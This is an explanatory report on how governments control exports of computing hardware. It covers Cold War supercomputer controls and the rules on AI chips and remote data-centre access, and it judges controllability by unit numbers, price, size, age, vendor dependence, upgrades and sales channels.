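# What makes a class of computing hardware controllable by governments

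## What does it mean for a class of computers to be controllable?

Export controls are laws that forbid companies from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence, which may carry conditions. Most controls cover weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Computers are dual-use goods with an unusually wide range of uses. A machine that forecasts the weather or simulates car crashes can also help design a warhead or break a code.

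The United States has restricted dual-use exports since the 1940s. In 1949 it and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), in which Western governments agreed on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study funded by the US Commerce Department, recounts that until the mid-1980s nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed explicit approval. The White House's stated reason for controlling the most powerful machines was their value for nuclear weapons, missiles, code-breaking, strategic defence and finding submarines.

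AI chips, the processors that companies install in data-centre servers to train and run AI models, raise a similar worry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers US export controls, has restricted them for several years. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, officials give their reasons: advanced models could help a hostile state to develop weapons of mass destruction, spy through computer networks, disrupt chosen targets or spread disinformation. (BIS now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where others write AI.)

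### Licences and thresholds

No government can examine every computer that crosses a border, so regulators set a performance level called a control threshold. Exporting a computer above the threshold requires a licence or carries special conditions, while sellers of computers below it are mostly free to export. In 1990 CoCom adopted a performance measure called Composite Theoretical Performance. It takes the speed at which a machine's processing elements can execute operations, adjusts it for the length of the numbers they handle, and gives a single figure in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

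The theoretical figure depends on the hardware alone, which is only part of what makes a computer useful. It doesn't change when better software makes programs run faster. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) point out in *High-Performance Computing* that a better compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, quite often doubles the speed of a program on the same machine.

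Thresholds based on performance ratings also go out of date quickly. In January 1993, according to the Washington Monthly, the ordinary licence threshold was 12.5 MTOPS, the level of a common office machine with an Intel 486 chip. The stricter regime for supercomputers began at 195 MTOPS under a 1991 US agreement with Japan, and at 1,500 from early 1994. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report to the US Congress, put most new desktop computers in 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, which is at least four times the 1994 supercomputer threshold.

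Since 2023 the United States has rated AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), the main controlled category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they also have a high performance density. Unlike MTOPS, which rated a whole computer, TPP rates a single chip, so regulators have to add up the chips to assess a data centre. The November 2026 rule does this, setting a threshold of 12 million "aggregate TPP" for computing power that a data centre supplies to companies from restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100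 or H200 chips. That is about 16,000 TPP per chip, more than three times the 4,800 limit.

Governments can require a licence without banning sales, and they can make the requirement stricter for some buyers than for others. In the early 1990s the United States and Japan put no controls on supercomputer sales to each other and asked little of allies such as Britain and France. South Korea and Sweden had to agree to a safeguards plan, some other countries also had to provide a certificate from their own government, and Iran could generally expect a refusal. Today's rules also vary by buyer. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which advanced AI chips need a licence, with an exception for American companies in five of them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another restricted country face the requirement wherever they operate. BIS reviews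 the new data-centre applications case by case and presumes approval for most shipments to the United Arab Emirates.

### The definition and its two cautions

Goodman and colleagues define controllability as the degree to which government agencies and vendors can monitor and regulate the sale, transfer and use of computer hardware with a tolerable amount of time, effort and money. The definition includes vendors because they do much of this work. They know their customers, deliver the machines and often repair them, and a government would need a far larger staff to gather the same knowledge by itself.

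Goodman and colleagues caution that controllability is a matter of degree. "Uncontrollable" is shorthand for very hard to control. How hard a machine is to control depends on such things as its size, its price, the number sold and how much its users need the maker's help.

The other caution is that "tolerable cost" is partly a judgement about harm. An official who believes that a diverted machine (one that reaches a user or a use its export terms forbid) would speed up a nuclear weapons programme will accept regular inspections more readily than a manufacturer who thinks diversion improbable or harmless and sees only lost orders. The Washington Monthly describes how the Defense Department withheld consent for an American company to sell computers to a chocolate factory in Brazil until it had assurances that nobody would divert them to nuclear weapons work. The magazine presented this as bureaucratic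 stalling. The department presumably thought the delay was justified to guard against a very bad outcome, and no technical fact about the computers could have settled the disagreement.

A class of hardware can therefore become more controllable, in this sense, without itself changing. If fear of its misuse grows, governments will accept costs they used to reject. But for some products, no plausible budget would be enough to control them.

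### Where a machine is, how it is configured, what it does

A controller may want to know three things about an exported computer, and they are not equally easy to learn.

The simplest thing to check about a large computer is its location. It is installed at a particular address, and someone who visits or services it can confirm that it is still there.

A computer's configuration, meaning the number of processors it contains and how they connect, can change without the machine being moved. Goodman and colleagues found this problem in two multiprocessor systems on sale in 1995, the Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge. Both manufacturers were confident that they knew where nearly every cabinet was, but they could not know how powerful each one was, because owners could buy a small version, too weak to need a special licence, and add processor boards themselves. The CS6400 accepted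 new boards even while it was running. An inspector would have to look inside the cabinet, and the finding would hold only until the next upgrade. For AI chips, the corresponding question is how many of them work together, so the 2026 rule counts computing power across "linked data centers" as well as within one.

Use is harder still to control, because it leaves the least evidence. Computers can log who runs which program, for how long, and with how much memory and processor time. Goodman and colleagues judged in their 1994 paper that such logs help give a general picture but are not enough to identify the problem a program is solving. A calculation of airflow around a vehicle, for example, may serve a car maker or a missile designer. The US responded to this difficulty with a safeguards plan for exported supercomputers that required strict control of passwords, advance selection of the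 programs that could run, no connection to outside networks, and daily inspection of the logs. Such close supervision is conceivable for a few dozen installations in sensitive places.

A chip's location can even be misleading, since the chip may sit in exactly the data centre for which the exporter sold it while a company in a restricted country rents its computing power over the internet. The 1994 paper treated remote access as a safeguard. It described a government-run computer in a NATO country, used by foreign scientists on site or remotely, as the arrangement least open to diversion. BIS now treats remote access through commercial data centres in third countries as a way around the controls. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad may need a new authorisation if the use of their computing capacity changes.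 BIS also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software with which shops and social media companies choose what to show their customers. That exemption makes sense as policy, but applying it requires knowing what the chips are used for, which is harder to check than where they are or who owns them.

### Control as delay, expense and risk

A control can be effective even if some forbidden machines reach restricted countries. Goodman and colleagues count it as effective when those countries face extra expense and delay, go without the vendor's support and training, run a high risk of detection, or have to fall back on a much worse technical approach. By this standard, a control is still effective if a government gets its supercomputer four years late, at triple the price and with nobody to repair it.

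The Soviet Union shows what such a handicap could look like. The most powerful computer it put into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, had a peak speed of 94 million floating-point operations per second. The American Cray-1, from the 1970s, had a peak of 160 million. Some of the gap came from Soviet industry's trouble making reliable chips and its cumbersome planning system, but export controls stopped Soviet users from closing it by buying Western computers. Goodman and colleagues know of few cases in which a country of concern covertly acquired and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War.

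Expense and delay can also push a country to build its own computers. India obtained a Cray X-MP for its weather bureau in 1986, under safeguards that barred its other scientists from using the machine. Annoyed by the restrictions and the price, Indian engineers used chips sold on the open market to build the Param 8600, a parallel computer with a peak of 1.5 billion operations per second, which they presented in 1992. The control delayed India by several years, but it also helped create a supplier that sold machines to Russia and other buyers.

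### The three premises

Whether a control is worth having depends on more than controllability. Goodman and colleagues rest the whole policy on three premises:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and without them people can solve these problems badly or not at all.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue such applications.
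3. The computers have features that permit effective control.

Whether a task needs powerful hardware often depends on how soon it must be finished. A slow computer may eventually break a code, but that is no use if the message is worthless after 24 hours. Other tasks need less computing power than one would expect. Designers of the F-22 fighter used powerful computers, but according to the study, machines well short of a supercomputer would have been enough. Withholding supercomputers would therefore not have prevented a similar design elsewhere. The premise about capable adversaries also has exceptions, because a country that can simulate an advanced fighter but cannot manufacture it gains little from the simulation.

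A control has no purpose if either of these two premises fails, and even a control with an excellent purpose may not work if the premise about the hardware fails. This can easily happen, because the premises depend on different things. Military needs and foreign ambitions determine whether a computer is dangerous in the wrong hands, but keeping it out of those hands depends on how manufacturers build and sell it, and they follow commercial demand. When millions of ordinary customers want a product, it spreads through shops and dealers to every country, however valuable it is to a weapons laboratory. A restricted buyer then gets it at modest cost through a middleman or from a supplier outside the control system.

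The premises can also weaken together. A 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Military applications were plentiful, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that would suffer severely without hardware the West could still withhold.

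### The Cray and the personal computer

Traditional Cray supercomputers were highly controllable. In the early 1990s, Cray Research had just over 300 of its main models and nearly 100 of a smaller one installed worldwide. Goodman and colleagues observed in 1994 that it was fairly easy to keep track of every one, because there were so few, they all came from one manufacturer, and they took considerable effort to install.

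Personal computers, by contrast, were hard to control because dozens of companies made them by the million and sold them through shops, where nobody asked buyers what they planned to do with them. Lachica (1985), in *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S*, reported that in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the Apple I and II, the Radio Shack TRS-80 and other machines that processed fewer than two million bits a second and had no more than 1.15 million bits of memory, about 144 kilobytes. CoCom had agreed to the change because manufacturers around the world were already making and selling such computers. Schrage (1984), in *Computer Export Rules Due*, gave a different reason: the simpler models were no longer advanced enough to pose a military threat. Officials in 1985 could therefore argue both that worldwide supply made the controls unworkable and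 that the computers' military irrelevance made them unnecessary.

Apple's Macintosh and the IBM PC-AT stayed under restriction after the 1985 release. The Stanford study lists the IBM PC-XT among the machines released that year, but Lachica (1987), in *U.S. Mulls Easing 16-Bit Computer Export Controls*, found American exporters still applying for licences to sell XTs to the Soviet bloc two and a half years later. The first release was therefore probably narrower than the study implies. Orders for more than ten XTs had to go to Paris for CoCom's approval. Taiwan and Singapore, meanwhile, let their manufacturers sell equivalent computers freely, so Soviet buyers could buy from them instead of waiting for the American paperwork.

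## How do number, price, size and age affect whether machines can be tracked?

A Cray supercomputer and an IBM personal computer differed in almost every way that matters to a regulator, so comparing the two can't show which differences made the Cray easier to control. In their 1995 study, Goodman and colleagues separately examined how many units of a model were in use, what its cheapest version cost, how large it was and how old it was. They also asked whether owners could upgrade the machine themselves and whether its maker sold it through dealers. These features affect whether anyone can still locate a computer a few years after its sale.

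### Number

A manufacturer that has sold only a dozen machines can telephone every customer to ask where the machines are. Goodman and colleagues thought it virtually impossible to know where all the machines are once tens of thousands have been sold.

Manufacturers keep customer databases that list each machine's location. An entry goes out of date when the owner moves the machine, sells it or closes down, so someone has to keep checking the entries. Each sale adds another machine to check. Beyond some number of machines, the company can't afford frequent checks, and the database gradually becomes less accurate.

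Companies told Goodman and colleagues that tracking became hard between about 200 units and several thousand. These estimates were opinions, and exporters who wanted looser controls had some reason to describe tracking as difficult. The General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (1998), an audit for the US Senate, complained that the study suggested "only vague thresholds" for its factors and gave no empirical evidence that the machines it called uncontrollable really were. The complaint is fair, since the researchers relied on what companies told them about when tracking became hard. One could test such an estimate by visiting a sample of addresses from a manufacturer's database and counting the missing machines, but the researchers had only about three months for the whole study.

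In 1995 Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand Challenge cabinets and was confident that it could locate nearly all of them, which is some evidence for the upper end of the range. The company may have been wrong, but it hoped for looser controls and so had little reason to exaggerate its confidence.

In their 1994 paper, Goodman and colleagues gave unit counts, presumably from the manufacturers' sales figures, for products including workstations and transputers. A workstation is a powerful desktop computer for engineers and scientists, and a transputer is a small British processor with built-in links for connecting it to others.

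| Product | Units sold or in use, early 1990s | Judgement in the 1994 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Cray supercomputers | Just over 300 main models, nearly 100 of a smaller one | Relatively easy to locate |
| Intel parallel supercomputers | 300–400 | Relatively easy to locate |
| Convex supercomputers | Over 1,100 | Relatively easy to locate |
| IBM RS/6000 workstations | Nearly 100,000 | Not easily controlled |
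| Transputers | Over 1 million | Not easily controlled |

The table has no product between Convex's 1,100 machines and IBM's nearly 100,000, so we can't tell from it where in that range tracking stops working.

Goodman and colleagues nevertheless offered a rule of thumb: governments should sharply reduce controls on any technology that has sold 100,000 units or more, unless they have compelling reasons to keep them. They argued that controls on such common products were "leaky" at best. Their economic argument was that the workstation market was about ten times the size of the supercomputer market, and that it is much easier to sell a hundred machines at $10,000 than one at $1 million. The 100,000 threshold is therefore a judgement about when controls become too weak to justify the lost sales. If the companies' estimates were even roughly right, tracking would have become difficult long before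 sales reached 100,000, so the rule favours keeping controls.

Goodman had chaired an earlier panel on the same question. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) proposed a production volume of at least a million as one test for a "commodity", a product so widely available that controlling it is pointless. A product could fail that test and still qualify on other grounds, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But Goodman helped to make both proposals within a few years, and their figures differ tenfold, which suggests that neither was based on measurement.

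The number of machines a government has to watch also depends on its own rules. In 1991 American officials still applied supercomputer controls to machines capable of 100 million floating-point operations per second or more, and experts expected desktop computers to pass that speed within the year. The National Academies panel warned that the number of sites to police would rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands, more than any agency could handle. The supercomputers themselves would have been no harder to find, but inspectors would have had to pick them out from many office machines.

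Raising the threshold shortens the list, but it also lets more machines go abroad. After the United States loosened its controls in 1996, exports to China of computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS rose from 23 that year to 123 in 1997, and the government allowed as many as 434 in the first three quarters of 1998 (Witucki, 2000). An official could monitor 23 machines in one country with a few visits a year, but by late 1998 the total may have been close to 600.

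### Price

Price matters for control mostly because it determines how many customers there are. According to Goodman and colleagues, once the cheapest version of a computer sold for less than about $500,000, many universities and company departments could afford it and approve the purchase themselves. At $100,000 to $200,000, the market was larger still.

If this is right, the number of buyers doesn't rise smoothly as the price falls. A cut from $900,000 to $600,000 might attract few new customers, while a cut from $600,000 to $450,000 could attract many, because a head of department could then sign the order. The two price steps reflect marketing experience in the mid-1990s rather than sales data, and they would presumably be lower in a country where universities had less to spend.

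Market figures from the period support the general pattern. Goodman and colleagues cite sales of $2.5 billion in 1994 for parallel computers and the larger multiprocessor machines, compared with a market of $30 billion for ordinary workstations and $75 billion for personal computers. Since a personal computer cost far less than a parallel one, the gap in the number of machines was much wider than the gap in revenue.

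Computing power also gets cheaper every year. The National Academies panel compared two workstations from the American manufacturer Sun. In 1985 a new Sun 3 cost about $10,000 for each million instructions it could execute per second, and by 1990 the latest model cost less than $750 for the same speed. At that rate, the price of computing power worth $1 million in 1985 would have fallen past both steps to under $75,000 five years later.

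A high price can also keep a machine out of a country directly. Goodman and colleagues observed in 1994 that few organisations in Russia could afford workstations costing tens of thousands of dollars, and that those that could had trouble getting them repaired. They observed that these problems were bigger barriers than export controls.

A price of half a million dollars makes machines easier to track because it deters most other buyers, leaving a short list of owners among whom an unusual purchase stands out. It wouldn't deter the buyers governments most want to stop, who are rarely short of money. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a U.S. Senate hearing in 1998 that weapons organisations in states of concern were technically sophisticated, well funded and strongly backed by their governments.

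### Size

The largest computers of the early 1990s needed liquid cooling, special power supplies and often a room built for the purpose. An owner who wanted to move one secretly had to prepare a second site and transport heavy equipment to it, and an inspector who visited the first site would find it gone. Smaller machines fit in a standard rack or on a desk and run in ordinary offices, so someone can carry them out of one building and plug them in at another.

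Goodman and colleagues did not specify the size below which a computer becomes easy to move. The National Academies panel set the threshold at one cubic metre, roughly the volume of a large refrigerator. This was also a judgement, and the threshold is low, since two people with a van can move much more than that in an evening.

Machines of a given power keep getting smaller as well as cheaper. By 1994 manufacturers could put thousands of microprocessors (processors on a single chip) into one air-cooled cabinet of reasonable size. By 1998, according to Reinsch's statement to the U.S. Senate, computers rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were small and easily transported. A few years earlier they would have counted as supercomputers under American rules.

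Size makes a machine easier to track only while it stays in one piece. Route Fifty's *A once mighty supercomputer to be dismantled, sold for parts* (2013) describes the plan to break up Encanto, a computer in New Mexico that had been the third fastest in the world five years earlier. In 2024 the US government auctioned another retired supercomputer, Cheyenne, online. Tom's Hardware reported that it drew 27 bidders and sold for $480,085. It had 8,064 processors, which sold for about $50 each on eBay, and the website estimated that its processors and memory could bring in around $700,000 if sold separately. A buyer would have struggled to hide the whole machine but could have posted its parts to thousands of addresses.

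Cheyenne's price also shows that machines get cheaper with age. Even without adjusting for inflation, this national supercomputer had fallen below $500,000, the price at which a university department in the 1990s could buy a machine without asking permission.

### Age and the second-hand market

The maker of a new computer knows its address because it has just delivered the machine there. A few years later, the owner replaces the computer and sells it to a dealer or another user. The buyer has no obligation to tell the maker, which may keep listing the machine at its old address.

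The best figures on how soon this happens come from one manufacturer of large computers. It told Goodman and colleagues that customers removed half of its machines within four years of installation and took nearly all of them out of service within eight to ten. The researchers also found extensive second-hand markets for models with a product cycle of one or two years, two to three years after those models were introduced. They concluded that multiprocessor machines of the mid-1990s became uncontrollable about two years after they first shipped.

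A two-year-old model can be hard to control even if most of its units are still where the maker installed them, because a restricted buyer needs only one machine, or a few. Suppose that customers own 4,000 units of a model and resell 5% of them. That puts 200 on the market, and a dealer can sell any of them without the maker's knowledge. If customers owned only 100 units, the same resale rate would release five, and the maker could probably find out what had happened to each. The two-year figure is therefore an informed judgement about models that sold in the thousands, and it shouldn't be applied to a product with a few dozen owners.

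By the late 1990s the second-hand trade was well established. When the Commerce Department announced the 1998 follow-up study, it described a worldwide market where buyers could get new and used high-performance computers by mail order and through third parties. Reinsch told the U.S. Senate that some used machines were for sale over the internet and that computers well above 2,000 MTOPS were freely available second-hand. He had an interest in saying so because he was defending the relaxation of 1996, but his critics had little evidence against him. The General Accounting Office couldn't establish whether anyone had improperly re-exported American machines from friendly countries, where they needed no licence. This is roughly what one would expect if nobody was tracking machines after they left their first owner.

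Even a careful owner can sell a machine to the wrong buyer. In 1998 Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, sold a surplus Intel Paragon, a parallel supercomputer of a type introduced in 1991. The buyer was Korber Jiang, a Chinese citizen whose company exported American goods to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Buys Back Computer Sold to Chinese Man*. Sandia bought back the computer in 1999. A congressman then said it could have been used to design nuclear weapons and called for the Energy Secretary to resign.

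Weigand (1999) told Congress that Sandia had followed its established procedures for disposing of equipment, but that nobody had thoroughly reviewed the machine for export control before offering it to the public. Robinson (1999) testified that the computer had never gone to China and that the buyer had never got it running, so the sale did no harm. But a weapons laboratory should be more alert to such risks than an oil company or a university disposing of old machines, yet Sandia noticed the problem only after the sale.

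Age reduces the value of a diverted machine, because a second-hand computer is usually several years behind the best. The National Academies panel therefore proposed "sunset" provisions, under which controls on a product would lapse after a fixed time unless an agency objected. It suggested ten years for products that cost $1 million or more and two years for those that cost $4,000 or less, with a sliding scale in between. The ten-year figure fits the manufacturer's report that nearly all large machines leave service within eight to ten years. The panel excluded equipment for making computers and chips. This equipment stays useful for much longer, because manufacturers keep making older components for cheap products and repairs.

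### Custom and standard parts

A restricted buyer who can't get a supercomputer may try to build one, so the controller also has to consider parts. In their 1994 paper, Goodman and colleagues distinguished standard parts, which anyone can buy off the shelf, from custom parts, which a manufacturer makes for its own machines.

Standard microprocessors were hard to control because manufacturers had produced the common types in volumes of 100,000 or more, and dealers outside the CoCom countries stocked them. Tens or hundreds fit in a suitcase, and owners replaced faulty chips instead of sending them back for repair. Custom parts are easier to control because they come in small quantities, reach few customers and have no easy substitute. A government that can track one essential custom part may not need to track the rest of the machine.

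Intel built most of the iPSC/860, a parallel supercomputer introduced in 1990, from ordinary memory chips, the same disks as most workstations, and the i860, a microprocessor on general sale. Goodman and colleagues thought that the hardest hardware to acquire would be the chips that passed messages between the processors. Intel made these chips itself, from designs by researchers at the California Institute of Technology. Anyone copying the machine would also have needed Intel's system software, which had taken hundreds of person-years to develop, because the hardware was nearly useless without it.

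The transputer had no such bottleneck, because each chip contained the links that joined it to its neighbours. A small company could design a board with ordinary software, buy the components and mount up to 32 transputers on it, and Russian factories could do the manufacturing. Several hundred transputers together had a theoretical peak of several hundred million operations per second, higher than the original Cray-1's. The maker would have had to disable the links to stop people from combining transputers, and the links were the main reason to buy one.

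IBM also offered clusters of RS/6000 workstations, joined by network boards and cables, and advertised that one had replaced a Cray X-MP supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Goodman and colleagues reasoned in 1995 that a collection of computers is only as controllable as its most controllable component, and most clusters of workstations had no component that was easy to control. In 2006 McLoughlin and Fergusson defined a high-performance computer as either a single machine or a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers.

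However, a cluster performed worse than its theoretical speed suggested. Its network was 10 to 100 times worse at carrying data between processors than the connections inside a purpose-built parallel computer. This hardly affected tasks that split into independent pieces, such as analysing a large set of images, but it greatly hindered weather prediction, where processors must exchange results constantly. A House Select Committee that examined China's acquisition of American technology also attributed the greater efficiency of traditional supercomputers to their custom-made components. Standard parts therefore gave a restricted buyer some of a supercomputer's capability, depending on the problem.

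Restricted countries did build such machines. India's Param used i860s and transputers. The 1995 study describes a Russian institute, Kvant, that had built systems with 32 i860 processors, and a dozen or more Chinese institutes with multiprocessor projects, many based on Western chips.

Western manufacturers were also moving to standard parts, because processors were expensive to design. According to Goodman and colleagues, a competitive microprocessor cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture, and only the workstation and personal computer markets were large enough to recover that cost. Cray Research used a standard chip, Digital Equipment's Alpha, in its T3D parallel supercomputer, so although the complete machine was still large, expensive and rare, its processors no longer were.

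### When the factors conflict

A machine that is hard to track on one of these four factors is usually hard to track on the others, so history is a poor guide to what each factor contributes. A cheap computer sells in large numbers, especially if it is small enough for an ordinary office, and large sales lead in time to a large second-hand market. Reinsch told the U.S. Senate that Cold War controls had helped to keep big machines with heavy support needs out of enemy hands but had failed to stop computers that sold by the thousand at low prices. This is good evidence for the combined effect of the factors, but it can't show whether the big machines were kept out of enemy hands because they were big, because they were few or because they needed so much support.

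The National Academies panel had to deal with products on which the factors disagreed. At one extreme it put "high-walls" products such as supercomputers, which manufacturers make in tens or hundreds, mark with serial numbers and often build too large to move unnoticed. At the other it put commodities, which had to meet at least six of these eight tests:

- manufacturers have made at least a million units;
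- a unit costs less than $25,000;
- it takes up less than one cubic metre;
- at least two countries outside CoCom produce it;
- buyers can get it in several ways, such as through chain stores or in bulk;
- buyers need no special qualifications;
- another product could do the same job;
- it needs no servicing, or companies other than the maker can service it.

Many products fell into the panel's "middle ground" between the two, including graphics workstations, chips that speed up mathematical calculations and signal processors for use on board vehicles. They sold in small numbers because they were new, specialised or expensive, but they were often too portable to protect with the methods used for supercomputers.

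An imaginary computer might cost $400,000, fit in a van and have 300 owners. The high price has kept the number down, so the maker can list every owner. But an owner can move the machine overnight, so the list may be wrong within days. The controller can make up for the small size by checking more often, which might be affordable for 300 machines but not for 30,000. Size and age probably matter most for products that sell in moderate numbers, because someone can check every unit if only 30 exist, even small ones, while some will go missing if there are a million, even if they are large.

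The panel's test counts all eight conditions equally, so a product could in principle fail on both number and price and still qualify as a commodity by meeting the other six. A machine that sells in the hundreds for half a million dollars is unlikely to qualify this way, but the test is only a rough guide because it allows the possibility.

A product also doesn't stay in its class for long. In 1991 the panel placed personal computers with Intel's 486 chip in the middle ground, and by January 1993 they were common office machines.

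## Why does it matter how much a machine depends on its maker?

One of the National Academies panel's eight tests for a commodity was whether the product could do without servicing from its maker. Most of the other tests describe a product at the time of sale, but servicing continues for years, so it can show what has become of a machine since then. A machine has high vendor dependence if it needs its maker for installation, upgrades, repair or software to stay useful. When the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) announced the 1998 follow-up study, it listed dependence on vendor support among the factors that determine which computers governments can control.

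### What service engineers see and what they can refuse

The maker of a large supercomputer sent its own staff to install and maintain the machine. Visiting engineers could see where the machine was and how many processors it held, and might learn something about who used it and for what. Goodman and colleagues wrote in 1995 that manufacturers relied extensively on these employees as their "eyes and ears" in the field. This monitoring cost governments little, because the engineers had to visit anyway.

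Manufacturers cooperated with export controls even though the engineers weren't inspectors and a company gains nothing by finding fault with a paying customer. In their 1994 paper, Goodman and colleagues explained that reputable firms turned away suspect buyers because an illegal sale could bring prosecution, financial loss and bad publicity. They credited this self-policing with much of the past success of export controls.

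A manufacturer can also refuse service. Someone who had secretly acquired a supercomputer couldn't ask for a spare part without revealing where the machine was, and without parts it would eventually stop working. In *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, Johnston (1998) attributes the difficulty of covert acquisition until the mid-to-late 1980s to the machines' need for prolonged vendor support, their large size, and the small number produced, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

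One proposal by Goodman and colleagues also used this dependence to reward compliance. A Russian site would begin with a small Western computer under joint supervision. Each year, as long as nobody had broken the agreement, the site would receive more processors, memory, storage and software. The Russians would always have something to lose by cheating, and Western staff would have a reason to keep returning.

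Cutting off service altogether hurts the customer, but it also ends visits by the maker's engineers. The government then learns less about the machine and has little left to threaten the customer with.

### Machines that run without help

By the mid-1990s, many powerful computers needed few service visits. The multiprocessor systems that Goodman and colleagues called uncontrollable in 1995 could run for years with little or no help from the manufacturer. Workstations ran for months without maintenance, although their faults were harder to diagnose and repair than a personal computer's.

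Ordinary customers had asked for machines that needed less service. A company that processes its orders on a computer doesn't want to wait for an engineer, and a manufacturer that sells reliable machines saves on service staff. The change made machines harder to control because the maker had fewer occasions to look at them and a diverted machine was hampered less by the lack of support.

Buyers at the top of the market depended on manufacturers for longer. Large configurations of massively parallel computers, which spread a problem over hundreds or thousands of processors, usually needed extensive help from the manufacturer to upgrade. Users also had to put considerable effort into tuning them and often had to rewrite their programs. A restricted buyer could obtain such a machine and still struggle to get good results from it.

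### Upgrades after the sale

Scalability is how far, and how easily, an owner can make a machine more powerful after buying it. In the 1990s, manufacturers of commercial parallel computers had to offer it because customers wanted to start small and expand as their needs grew.

The PowerChallenge, a multiprocessor computer from Silicon Graphics, shows how this affected export controls. In March 1994 it cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen, the maximum, or about $64,000 and $67,000 per processor. A customer therefore had no obvious financial reason to buy the large version at the start. To expand a machine of this type, the owner switched it off, inserted new processor boards and restarted it. Most programs ran as before and could use the extra processors.

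As with the Challenge and the CS6400, such upgrades get around a rating based on the configuration at export. The exporter can ship the two-processor version without special conditions, and a year later the owner can get more boards from a dealer or a second-hand machine. Each board is too weak to attract attention by itself. Goodman and colleagues concluded that the main barrier to high performance had become financial rather than technical.

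Moving the threshold doesn't solve this, because wherever regulators set it among computers of this kind, some model just below it will be easy to expand past the threshold. American rules still had this gap in 1998. A buyer in China could give notice of a computer rated below 7,000 MTOPS, the level at which civilian buyers needed a licence, and then add processors rated below 2,000 MTOPS, which required no notice.

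It is less clear how often anyone did this. Johnston relays reports from June 1997 that China had "hundreds" of American computers above 2,000 MTOPS, obtained by buying models rated at about 1,900 and adding boards. Two months earlier, Reinsch had told Congress of 47 American supercomputers in China. Either secret upgrades or exaggeration would explain the difference. When the General Accounting Office asked government agencies about violations in 1998, they gave it no evidence that any country of concern had upgraded American machines beyond the permitted level. This is weak evidence against such upgrades, because an owner who installs a board without the manufacturer's help leaves no record for an agency to find.

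The General Accounting Office recommended that the government assess two remedies. One was to review each computer at the highest performance it could reach, so that a two-processor PowerChallenge would count as an eighteen-processor one. Goodman and two co-authors thought in 1998 that this would remove the worry about unnoticed upgrades, but it would also put many small customers who never intended to expand through a review meant for supercomputers. The other remedy was to physically alter exported machines so that they couldn't accept more boards, but this would remove a feature that customers expected.

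An AI chip's owner can't raise its total processing performance (TPP) by plugging in more processors, so the rating given at export stays accurate for that chip. But the owner can expand the data centre by adding servers, and the maker of the existing chips doesn't need to be present when new ones are installed.

### Sales through dealers

Companies such as Cray and Convex usually sold their largest machines directly and knew where each was going before it left the factory. Makers of workstations and smaller multiprocessors used intermediaries. Digital Equipment sold all its models through a network that included dealers, systems integrators (who assemble complete installations from several companies' products) and value-added resellers (who add their own software or equipment and sell the package). It dealt directly only with large corporate accounts.

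In such a network the manufacturer knows the dealer and the dealer knows the customer, but no company sees the whole path from the factory to the user. A dealer who buys in bulk may not have a customer yet, so the manufacturer has no user to check. American rules required exporters of larger systems to confirm the end use, but Goodman and colleagues thought this only partly solved the problem.

The exporters' records were poor. From 1996, American companies had to keep the name and address of every end user and intermediary for computers above 2,000 MTOPS. The General Accounting Office found that one company had reported a single intermediary, although its officials admitted to using several resellers. Another listed the end use of several computers as "resale". A third did better because its contracts required resellers to identify the end users and obtain statements from them.

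Even a signed statement can be worthless. In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese scientific institute, but the machine changed hands again before delivery and went to a different institute, in Changsha, in March 1997. China's trade ministry later told American officials that the Changsha institute didn't exist and that the real buyer was a company, Yuanwang, which reportedly belonged to a defence commission. Sun recovered the computer that November, after American officials raised the alarm.

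A manufacturer can also know its customer's name without finding out who the customer is. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had obtained several Silicon Graphics computers, rated at about 4,500 MTOPS, for the nuclear weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70. According to Johnston, the company said it hadn't recognised the laboratory's official name, and that Russian officials had told it the computers were for environmental science. The laboratory's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives, so Silicon Graphics could have found out who the customer was in a few minutes. The failure therefore had little to do with the number of dealers between the company and the laboratory.

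### Software that only the maker has

A maker can withhold source code as well as hardware. Goodman and colleagues argued in 1994 that the source code of a parallel computer's system software was "perhaps the most controllable part" of the machine. Source code is the version that programmers write and can change. Customers normally receive a translated version that runs on one type of hardware. Anyone can copy this version, but adapting it to a different computer is nearly impossible without the source code, which manufacturers kept to themselves.

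A lack of software mainly hinders people who want to build their own supercomputer. Someone who diverts a complete machine probably gets working software with it and misses only later updates and corrections. The obstacle also shrinks when a free substitute appears. By 1994 the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory had released Parallel Virtual Machine, a program anyone could download that let a cluster of workstations work on a single problem. A country can also pay its own programmers to write the software. The Indian centre that developed the Param computers employed more than a hundred software developers.

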